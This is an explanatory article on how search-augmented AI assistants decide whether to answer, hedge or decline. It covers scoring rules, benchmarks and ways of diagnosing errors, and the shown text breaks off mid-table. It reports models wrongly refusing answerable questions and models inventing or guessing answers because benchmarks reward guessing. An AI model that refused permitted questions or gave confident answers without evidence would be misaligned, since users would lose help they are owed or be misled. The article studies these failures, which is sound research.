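# When an AI assistant that searches should answer, hedge or decline

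## How a searching assistant produces an answer, and what can go wrong

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that receives documents from a search before or while it answers a question. Firms build such assistants to answer questions about staff rules, product catalogues and client files, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes that work similarly. A language model's training data stops at a certain date and excludes most private documents, so the search supplies text that the model has not seen. The assistant can still invent an answer, add a claim that the documents do not support, or decline a question that it could have answered.

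The term *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, who connected a text-generating model to an index of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages. They called the facts stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) its parametric memory, and the index its non-parametric memory. An answer can draw on either. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages held the answer. A system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. This ability is mostly helpful for trivia, but it is a risk when someone asks about one firm's leave policy, because the answer may have no source in the firm's documents.

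### One question and three sets of pages

Take an invented case. An employer runs an assistant over its staff-benefits pages, and someone asks whether contractors can take parental leave. The right reply depends on what the search brings back:

- The pages answer the question. One of them contains the rule "Contractors engaged for over twelve months may take six weeks of unpaid parental leave."
- The pages cover only employees. The rule is "All employees may take sixteen weeks of paid parental leave", and contractors appear nowhere.
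- The pages contradict each other. One has the twelve-month rule for contractors, and another has "Contractors are not eligible for parental leave."

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the policy pages into chunks and indexes them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that cutting at a fixed length is fast but can split a passage in the middle of a thought. The contractors' six weeks could end up in one chunk and the twelve-month condition in the next.

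When a question arrives, the assistant can search with the words as typed, or a model can rewrite them first, since short questions seldom resemble the documents that answer them. One method has the model draft a made-up answer and searches with that, because a policy page should look more like an answer than a question. Tang and colleagues note that the search may then match the drafted text whether or not the documents support it. If the model rewrites a question badly, the only sign is a weaker answer.

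The search often combines two methods. Keyword search matches exact terms, so it works well for names and codes but misses a page about "contingent workers" when the question uses "contractors". Embedding search can find that page because it turns the query and every chunk into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The system then merges the two rankings and may use a second model to re-sort the best candidates.

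The highest-ranked passages go into the prompt with the builder's instructions and the question. All the text the model sees for one request is its context. The prompt can also include worked examples, and the model tends to follow their pattern without any change to its weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) says that how this happens is still largely unknown, and argues that the context may act like a small, temporary update of the weights. The model then writes its answer piece by piece. Each piece depends on both the context and the weights, so the answer isn't confined to what the passages say.

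*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested a whole pipeline of this kind. The assistant searched the wiki of the video game Minecraft, 2,642 pages cut into 11,612 chunks, and passed five chunks to the model for each question. On 700 questions that the wiki answered, the chunk the question was based on was among those five 91.0% of the time. For the other 63 or so, the model had to respond without it. The context doesn't show whether the search missed a page or nobody wrote one, so an assistant can face the employees-only version of the leave question even when the firm has a good page on contractors.

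### When the model runs the search

In the sequence above, the designer fixed the order of the steps in advance. An agent is a model that chooses its own tool calls over several steps. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two by who controls the order of events. The number of searches does not separate them, because a fixed program can also search five times. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) credits two earlier systems, WebGPT and ReAct, with making explicit the pattern in which the model issues an action, takes in the result and continues reasoning.

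*Agentic-R* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes down what information is still missing, then composes a search query. The search tool returns passages, which are added to the context. This repeats until the model judges that it has enough information, and then it writes the final answer. For the leave question, a first search for "parental leave" might return only the page for employees. The model would then write down that contractors aren't covered and search for "contractor benefits", which may or may not return the twelve-month rule.

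Unlike a single pass, the loop can recover from a bad first query. But something has to decide after each round whether to search again, and it can stop one round too soon or continue when there is nothing left to find. Tang and colleagues think a fixed sequence may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions.

### What the model knows and what the passages hold

The model's weights and the retrieved passages can each contain the answer or lack it, so there are four possible situations. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sort questions into these situations with two tests. They count a model as knowing the answer if it gets the question right often enough over repeated tries without passages. They count the passages as holding the answer if a second model judges that they contain or directly imply it. The table gives the right behaviour in each case.

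| | Passages hold the answer | Passages do not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Answer | Answer from trained-in knowledge and ignore the unhelpful passages, provided the builder allows answers from outside the documents |
| **Model does not know it** | Answer from the passages | Decline |

Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on 3,610 items from Natural Questions. Only the passages held the answer for 2,125 questions, both the passages and the model had it for 204, only the model for 40, and neither for 1,241, about a third of the total. A stronger model could answer many more of these questions from memory. It would help little with a private leave policy, which general training never covered, so a staff-benefits assistant almost always handles questions its model can't answer from memory. When neither source has the answer, Sun and colleagues'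 training data marks even the true answer as a response to avoid, because training a model to give it without evidence would encourage guessing.

The top-right cell is the debatable one. Both Sun and colleagues and *ERA* (2026), which uses the same four cells, treat "I don't know" in that cell as excessive caution. That seems right for trivia but nearly the opposite of right for the benefits assistant. A model may well have learned that contractors at most firms get no parental leave, but this doesn't establish the policy at the firm in question.

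A builder therefore has to choose and instruct the model accordingly. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested advice assistants on three-part questions whose reference material often covered only some of the parts. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The pilot had only 30 cases, but the drop is too large to attribute to noise.

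Contradictory pages fit the table badly. Under the test that Sun and colleagues use, they could count as holding the answer, because one of them does contain it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, prefer to use sufficient context, meaning retrieved text with all the information needed for a definite answer, and they class contradictory text as insufficient. They also distinguish sufficiency from relevance. A passage explaining what a 404 error is would be highly relevant to the question of which laboratory's room 404 gave the error its name, but it wouldn't help answer it. Likewise, the employees-only page is highly relevant to the leave question but doesn't help answer it.

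Insufficient in this sense need not mean that the assistant should decline. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that the right response depends on why the sources disagree:

- If one source is out of date, the assistant should go by the newer one, and may mention the older.
- If experts or opinions differ, it should lay out the positions neutrally.
- If a source is simply wrong, it should disregard that source.
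- If the sources describe different things that can all be true, it should combine them.

In 458 search queries chosen because they were likely to produce conflicts, annotators found 62 cases of outdated information and only 5 of misinformation. Errors in a company's own pages probably also come mostly from age. If the page that excludes contractors dates from 2022 and the twelve-month rule from this year, the assistant can answer. If neither page has a date, the assistant should report both rules and name someone who can settle the matter.

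### Four outcomes

Each response is then a correct answer, a wrong answer, a correct decline or a wrong decline. A grader can't judge a decline without knowing which pages the assistant had. For example, the reply "The policy pages don't cover contractors, so please check with HR" is a correct decline if the assistant had only the pages about employees, but a wrong one if it had the pages that answer the question.

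Assistants wrongly decline questions often enough to matter. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave short factual questions to Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model. Without passages, it declined none of the questions it should have answered. With ten irrelevant passages in the prompt, it declined 35.5% of them, but it declined none when one of the ten passages was useful.

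Wrong answers take more than one form. Thakur and colleagues asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives in Minecraft, using a copy of the wiki that ended before the item was documented. The correct answer is four. Gemma 4 31B correctly declined, replying that the context did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, invented a figure of eight. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and would therefore provide zero points. This last response can look cautious, but it treats the item's absence from the documents as proof that it does not exist. An assistant makes the same mistake if it answers "No, contractors can't take parental leave" based on a page about employees, even though that answer might be true.

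### False and ungrounded

An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, whether or not the passages are right. The word *hallucination* covers both false statements and unsupported ones. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with different tests. A faithfulness test flags an answer if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. A factual test flags it only if the reference text contradicts a claim or if some specific, checkable claim is untrue. If an answer adds a true claim that is missing from the reference text, the faithfulness test flags it but the factual test does not. Conversely, an assistant that accurately repeats an outdated leave policy gives an answer that is grounded but wrong.

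Valjakka and colleagues want answers on trivia benchmarks judged by whether they are true, but they accept that faithfulness to the source is often the proper aim when a system answers from documents. Mohammadi applies faithfulness strictly and counts an unsupported addition as an error even when it is true, because readers cannot tell which sentences came from the source. Strengthening a source's claim is also an error. In that pilot, the material stated that many job sites prohibit bots, but the answer was a flat "no". An assistant makes the same error if it tells a contractor who has worked for three months "Yes, you can take parental leave" and omits the twelve-month condition.

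### What counts as declining

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and scores it from 0, a full answer, to 1, a complete refusal. The score depends on three values, which measure whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response are compatible with human values. If any of the three is zero, the system abstains completely. If all are at their maximum, it answers, and in between the designer decides how to combine them. For the benefits assistant, the three corresponding reasons to abstain might be a question about "their leave" that doesn't say who "they" are, a rule that the assistant cannot find, and a request for a colleague's medical records.

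The wording also varies. A model may say that it cannot help or does not know, dispute the question, set out several views without choosing one, or answer cautiously with a disclaimer. Wen and colleagues count "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, but Mohammadi scores a hedged guess like any other claim. Mohammadi's rule is safer where people act on the answer, since a contractor planning a birth will remember the guess. For agents, *AgentAbstain* (2026) also counts a request for clarification as abstention.

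The survey's definition includes refusals of harmful requests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) excludes those and covers questions that have no definite answer because key details are missing, the premise is false, the information is out of date or the matter is one of opinion. Its narrower sense of abstention, deliberately withholding a direct answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, suits a searching assistant better. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) gives a practical reason to separate this kind of abstention from refusals of harmful requests: uncertainty and policy violations are different causes that need different fixes. The two kinds may not be fully separate inside a model, though. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that pushing the small model Qwen3-4B towards one kind of refusal also affected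 the others.

Mixing policy refusals with "don't know" responses also distorts the scores. Under the default prompt in Mohammadi's pilot, Llama 3.1 8B refused 12% of the question parts on safety or policy grounds, although the questions concerned visas, university admissions and job applications. Counting those refusals as withholding would have made the model look more careful than it was. The prompt in *Know2Guess* (2026) separates the two by making the model choose between one code for "don't know" and another for a policy refusal.

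An assistant that correctly declines to answer can also help obtain the missing answer. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a hypothetical HR bot at a firm of five hundred people. An employee asks it about parental leave for adoption, which the policy document does not explicitly settle. The bot sends the HR team a short question with ready-made options. Someone on the team picks one in thirty seconds, and the bot stores the ruling and uses it to answer the next employee who asks.

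## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

A builder comparing two assistants has to assign a value to right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and those values can reverse the ranking. Suppose a bold version of the benefits assistant answers nearly everything and is sometimes wrong, while a cautious version declines whenever the pages leave any doubt. The bold version will probably score higher if only correct answers count, but the cautious one may be better once the score also penalizes wrong answers, which can lead someone to plan leave they can't take.

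A simple score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer, so c is the cost of an error measured in correct answers. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. Answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the assistant should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with c = 3 and 90% with c = 9. With c = 0, any guess is worth making. It's often easier to choose the threshold first and calculate c from it. For example, a threshold of 95% means c is 19.

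Declining also inconveniences the employee, who then has to write to HR and wait. If the assistant loses d points for declining, the confidence it needs to answer falls to (c − d)/(1 + c), which is 80% when c = 9 and d = 1.

The harm an error does also differs between questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A benefits assistant could likewise require less confidence to answer a question about the HR office's opening hours than one about who qualifies for leave.

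### Why ordinary tests favour guessing

Most tests of language models set c at zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a large part of why models still invent answers.

The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates how much is missing altogether. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

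Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers choose models and methods partly by their test scores. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

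In one comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. When a search finds no clear answer, an assistant graded on accuracy alone can still score higher by guessing than by declining.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty, and the confidence needed to answer, in the instructions of existing tests. Some human exams work like this, and the SAT, the American college admission test, used to. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The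 table gives the average score per question with c = 1.

| Model | Question alone | Scoring rule stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, though for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 the consistency check helped more. When GPT-5 was given only the question, the check cut its wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

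Stating the rule did not make the models careful enough for high stakes. With c = 3 or c = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

The incentive argument has limits. The proof shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not how much of the hallucination in real models results from this incentive. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The proof also assumes that every question has an answer that would earn the point, so it doesn't cover tests that include unanswerable questions and give credit for declining them. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstained leaves out hedged answers.

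Follow-up work partly supports the argument. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, for several frontier models, higher accuracy did not go with better calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Some models with only 4 billion parameters were about as well calibrated as frontier ones. This is a good reason to measure accuracy and calibration separately.

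Penalising wrong answers is harder in training than in a test. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model trained with a fixed penalty learns a single tolerance for risk and can't adapt it to users with different needs. An earlier method varied the confidence target in the prompt, but this failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets.

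### Coverage and risk

A single score mixes how often a system answers with how good its answers are. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of its answers that are wrong.

Their example has one system that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Per 1,000 questions, the scores come out as follows:

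| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.5 | 720 |
| Wrong answers | 0.5 | 80 |
| Abstentions | 950 | 200 |
| Score with c = 1 | 49 | 640 |
| Score with c = 9 | 45 | 0 |

The two systems tie when 49.5 − 0.5c = 720 − 80c, which gives c ≈ 8.4. The system with 80% coverage gives 750 more answers than the other, with 670.5 more correct and 79.5 more wrong, so the extra answers are 89.4% correct on balance. That is the accuracy the break-even rule requires when c is about 8.4. The extra answers raise the score if c is lower than this and reduce it if c is higher.

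A builder with c = 9 may still do better with the system that answers more often. Its 800 answers are 90% right on average, so some may be much more reliable than others. Zhang and colleagues note that it might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident 5%. If its confidence scores help separate right answers from wrong ones, withholding the least confident answers would raise its total above zero, perhaps well above 45.

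A risk-coverage curve shows whether this would work. The builder records a confidence score for each answer and withholds every answer below some threshold. The builder then lowers the threshold in steps, letting more answers through, and plots the risk at each level of coverage. If the scores are informative, risk starts low and rises as less certain answers are included, but if they carry no information, the curve is roughly flat because the withheld answers are no worse than the rest. For a given c, the builder should keep lowering the threshold until the next batch of answers is right only c/(1 + c) of the time.

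The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. But that number includes levels of coverage that nobody would use. A firm that needs its assistant to handle most questions should look at the part of the curve between, say, 60% and 90% coverage.

Two systems with different coverage can mislead anyone who compares them by other single numbers:

- Accuracy over all questions treats an abstention as if it were an error.
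- The share of all questions answered wrongly treats an abstention as if it were a correct answer, so a system can improve it by withholding answers at random.
- Accuracy over answered questions ignores abstentions, so a system can improve it by answering only the easiest questions.

Zhang and colleagues instead compare risk at matched coverage because they are testing confidence thresholds against models trained to abstain. Varying a threshold produces a curve of risk against coverage, but a trained model usually gives only one point. They therefore set the threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions, then see which makes fewer errors.

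### What AA-Omniscience measures

The choice of score matters just as much on public leaderboards. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The test's net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it by the same amount and abstentions leave it unchanged, so a score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This is the c = 1 rule, with a break-even point of 50%.

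Artificial Analysis (2025) found that frontier models scored only slightly above 0 at the launch in November 2025. By autumn 2026 the best score was 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. It had also removed the questions it had published and corrected faulty ones, so the old and new scores aren't directly comparable. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

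Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks models separately on three measures:

- **Net score:** Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.
- **Accuracy:** Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 68%.
- **Hallucination rate:** Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11% and Command A+ with 14%.

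The hallucination rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It differs from both risk and the share of all questions answered wrongly.

We can estimate the leaders' mix of right, wrong and other responses from the published figures. Claude Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of questions wrongly, since 68 − 22 = 46, and abstained or gave a partial answer on about 10%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 69%, and its risk, excluding partial answers, would be about 24%. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply about 59% right, 5% wrong and 36% abstained or partial.

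Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong ones. With these responses, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a correct one. With a penalty of c = 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would score around 18 per 100 questions and Claude Fable 5.1 around −130. The models might respond differently if the prompt stated that penalty.

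The lowest hallucination rate is not a good guide on its own either. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% but wasn't among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

These results are useful but indirect evidence for choosing a model for a benefits assistant. They show how a model behaves when its memory fails, but not whether it can tell that a page about employees doesn't answer the question about contractors.

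### Pairing answerable and unanswerable questions

AA-Omniscience compares each response with a known answer, so it can't show how a system handles questions that nobody could answer. But a system that declines everything would get full marks on a test made only of unanswerable questions, so a useful test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built a set of 1,188 questions, balanced between answerable and unanswerable. They selected the unanswerable questions by hand from existing collections, then searched other collections for answerable ones with similar meaning and length. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is paired with a question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state,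 is paired with a question that specifies the country.

Without this matching, the two kinds of question might differ in ways unrelated to whether an answer exists. If most of the unanswerable questions were long or about odd subjects, a system could score well by declining anything long or odd. It would then decline complicated questions from ordinary employees.

Xie and colleagues report accuracy separately for the answerable and unanswerable halves of the set. Of nine models tested without search, the small model Hermes3-3B abstained on the most unanswerable questions (60.8%) but got the fewest answerable ones right (35.0%). Anyone who saw only the unanswerable half would have picked it as the most careful model. You also can't tell from the 35.0% whether it mostly answered the rest wrongly or mostly declined, so it's worth counting wrong answers and abstentions separately too.

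For an assistant that answers from documents, a builder can make more closely matched pairs than these by keeping the question the same and changing the pages. The leave question is answerable when the pages include the twelve-month rule, but not when the assistant has only the page about employees. Someone should check that no other passage reveals the rule. Since the wording is the same in both cases, the assistant has to judge from the pages whether it can answer.

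A balanced set is good for measuring each kind of error, but its overall score won't match the assistant's score in use. With c = 1, an assistant that never declines and gets 90% of answerable questions right scores 800 on 1,000 answerable questions. It scores 620 if 10% of the 1,000 are unanswerable, and −100 if half are. The builder should measure the error rates on the balanced set and then weight them by the mix of questions employees actually ask.

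### How far to trust a model as judge

A grader has to decide whether each response is an answer or an abstention. This can be hard because models abstain in many different words. Most large tests use another language model as the grader. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-5.6 Luna to sort responses into correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted.

To check their judges, Xie and colleagues had three models judge the same responses. Pairs of models agreed on average 92.3% of the time on whether a response abstained and 89.4% of the time on whether an answer was correct. They also compared their main judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one human annotator on 100 responses to unanswerable questions, and the two agreed on 84.

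The lower figure is more informative, since models can agree with one another because they share the same mistake. It is also a rough estimate. With 100 responses, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 90%, and a second person might have disagreed with the first. GPT-4o-mini was also judging responses it had written. A newer judge may do better, but builders need to check this on their own data.

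In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response an abstention and the human did not. Xie and colleagues consider this acceptable because it doesn't systematically favour any one model. It is more of a problem for a builder who penalises errors heavily. If the human was right each time, the judge counted 10 wrong answers as abstentions and 6 abstentions as wrong answers. With c = 9, the first kind of mistake adds 90 points and the second removes 54, so the assistant's score is 36 points too high per 100 questions.

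Judges probably need the clearest instructions for hedged answers. The grading instructions that Xie and colleagues used for answerable questions count a response as correct when it names Barack Obama's daughters, even if it admits to being unsure. But their definition of abstention includes responses that withhold a direct answer by expressing uncertainty. A judge could therefore count the same kind of hedged guess as correct on the answerable half of the test and as an abstention on the other half, so an assistant that hedged everything might score well on both.

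A builder can prevent this by applying Mohammadi's rule to both halves, so that a hedged guess always counts as an answer. Two people should then use that rule to label a few hundred responses, including many hedged ones, and compare their labels with the judge's. They should keep separate counts of wrong answers the judge didn't mark as wrong and abstentions it marked as wrong.

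## Tracing wrong and unsupported answers

A score shows how often an assistant is wrong but not what to repair. If a contractor gets a wrong answer about parental leave, the search may have missed the right page, the model may have misread it, or the model may have cited a page that doesn't support the claim. It's quickest to check for these faults in a fixed order:

1. **Did the passages contain enough to answer the question?** If not, look at the search and the document collection.
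2. **If they did, did the model use them?** If not, look at the model, the prompt and the other text in the context.
3. **Does each cited passage support its claim?** A wrong citation can accompany a right answer, so check this even when the answer looks fine.

The order matters because a model can produce the same wrong sentence by inventing a rule or by overlooking one in its context. The builder also needs a log of the exact text the model received, since the same search may return different passages later.

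### Checking whether the passages were enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the first check precisely. A question has sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in that context. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a builder can apply it to live questions. The plausible answer doesn't have to be true. An outdated leave page can be sufficient context for an outdated answer, and then the repair is to update the page.

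The rules that come with the definition allow an answer to draw on up to four linked facts, but they don't let the reader supply a missing link. A passage that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother, New York, doesn't establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille does. By the same reasoning, a rule for "all employees" doesn't settle the question about contractors unless another passage shows whether contractors count as employees.

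To test whether the check could be automated, Joren and colleagues compared automatic methods with human labels on 115 questions and their passages. They made the set hard by including passages closely related to the question that didn't answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93.0% of the time, and 87.0% without the example. Searching the passages for the known right answer matched the labels 80.9% of the time, and this method works only when someone already has that answer.

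The prompt made the model list the questions it would need to resolve, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic, and answer them one by one before giving its label. For the leave question, a good list would include "Does this policy treat contractors as employees?"

The 93% comes from eight mistakes in 115, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%. A builder should test the rater on a few hundred questions from the assistant's own logs.

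When the retrieved passages don't contain enough to answer the question, someone who knows the policies should look for the right page in the collection. If the page is there, the search missed it, as happened with 9% of the answerable questions in *DeclineCraft*. To confirm this, they can paste the page into the context and ask again. A correct answer means the model can read the page and the search was at fault. If the page isn't in the collection, no change to the search will help.

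### What models did with enough text and too little

Joren and colleagues also ran five models on the 115 labelled questions. The models date from 2024, so the results are out of date, but they show why the two situations need separate scores. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Enough: correct | Enough: declined | Enough: wrong | Too little: correct | Too little: declined | Too little: wrong |
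|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on only 3.2% of questions when the passages were sufficient, but on 36.5% when they weren't. Tests using only sufficient passages would have made it look like the safest of the five models. GPT-4o was wrong least often when the passages were insufficient. Only about 52 questions had insufficient passages, so one answer changes a model's error rate on them by roughly two points.

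Four of the five models were wrong on more than a tenth of the questions they had enough text to answer, and better search can't fix those errors. Some came from failing to combine facts or do arithmetic. In others, the source disagreed with the answer key, so the grader marked a faithful answer as wrong. Joren and colleagues often couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

Their prompt probably made matters worse. It told the model to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", but not what to do if the results held no answer. Mohammadi's pilot found far fewer unsupported claims after adding an instruction to point out gaps, so an assistant with such an instruction might do better than the right-hand side of the table suggests.

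Newer models do well on a related test. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) measures whether models invent evidence for a metric that is missing from a long document. On its 204 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable. It is probably also easier to notice that a metric appears nowhere in a document than to notice that a page full of leave rules for employees has no rule for contractors.

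### Whether adding passages makes a model bolder

Joren and colleagues report that models declined fewer questions when given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining every question to 18.6% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. A model should answer more questions when it has more information, so this drop isn't a fault in itself. Without passages, Gemini had declined every question in FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, but the supplied pages contained enough information to answer 77.4% of them.

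Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all the questions and the second covers only those whose passages lacked enough information, which may well be harder.

The baselines for a later experiment in the same study allow a fairer comparison, because they cover the same questions with and without passages. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from Musique and HotPotQA, which often require combining several facts. Passages increased the share of wrong answers in only one of the four comparisons, Llama on Musique, from 20.8% to 26.8%. The share fell in the other three, most for Mistral on HotPotQA, from 60.4% to 44.2%. So passages can lead a model to give wrong answers, but overall they helped these two models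 more than they hurt.

### Right answers from insufficient passages

On the larger question sets, leading models were still right 35–62% of the time when the rater found the passages insufficient. Joren and colleagues give several reasons. The model may have learned the answer in training, or the one fact that the passages lack. It may correctly guess which meaning of an ambiguous question the user intended. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year, a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

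Mistakes by the rater or the grader also contribute. On the 115 questions that people labelled by hand, models were right only 8–23% of the time when the passages were insufficient. The questions differ, so this doesn't show how much of the gap comes from labelling errors.

Because the leave question has a yes-or-no answer, an assistant that replies "No" from the employees-only page may be right by luck, and a test that checks only the final answer would give it full credit. The builder should also take a sample of correct answers and check whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question, especially when the facts are private and the model can't have learned them in training.

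### Combining sufficiency with confidence

A system that declined whenever the rater found the passages insufficient would lose all those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's label with the model's confidence in its own answer. For open models, they measured confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asking the model whether they were correct. For proprietary models, where so many calls would cost too much, they asked the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each.

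A logistic regression, a simple formula that weights the two signals, then estimated the chance that the answer was wrong. The system withheld any answer for which that chance was above a chosen threshold. This method, called selective generation, works with any model because it leaves the model unchanged.

At a given coverage, combining confidence with the sufficiency label raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10% compared with confidence alone, depending on the model and the questions. For Gemma 2 27B on HotPotQA, the gain exceeded 10% at the strictest threshold. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it exceeded 5% at around 70% coverage. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where it got only 18.4% of questions right overall and the fitted formula gave the sufficiency label no weight.

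The rater here was FLAMe, a smaller model that read the passages in chunks of 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) and labelled the whole context sufficient if any single chunk was. This could produce the wrong label when an answer depends on two chunks, such as one with the contractors' six weeks and another with the twelve-month condition. A model that can read all the passages at once avoids this problem.

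Joren and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which means they trained the models further, here on 2,000 questions with passages. They trained one version only on the right answers. For two others, they replaced the answers to 20% of the questions with "I don't know", choosing those questions either at random or from the ones with insufficient passages. The table gives the percentages of correct, declined and wrong responses on Musique.

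| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: declined | Llama: wrong | Mistral: correct | Mistral: declined | Mistral: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 53.6 | 26.8 | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 |
| Right answers only | 29.2 | 31.4 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 |
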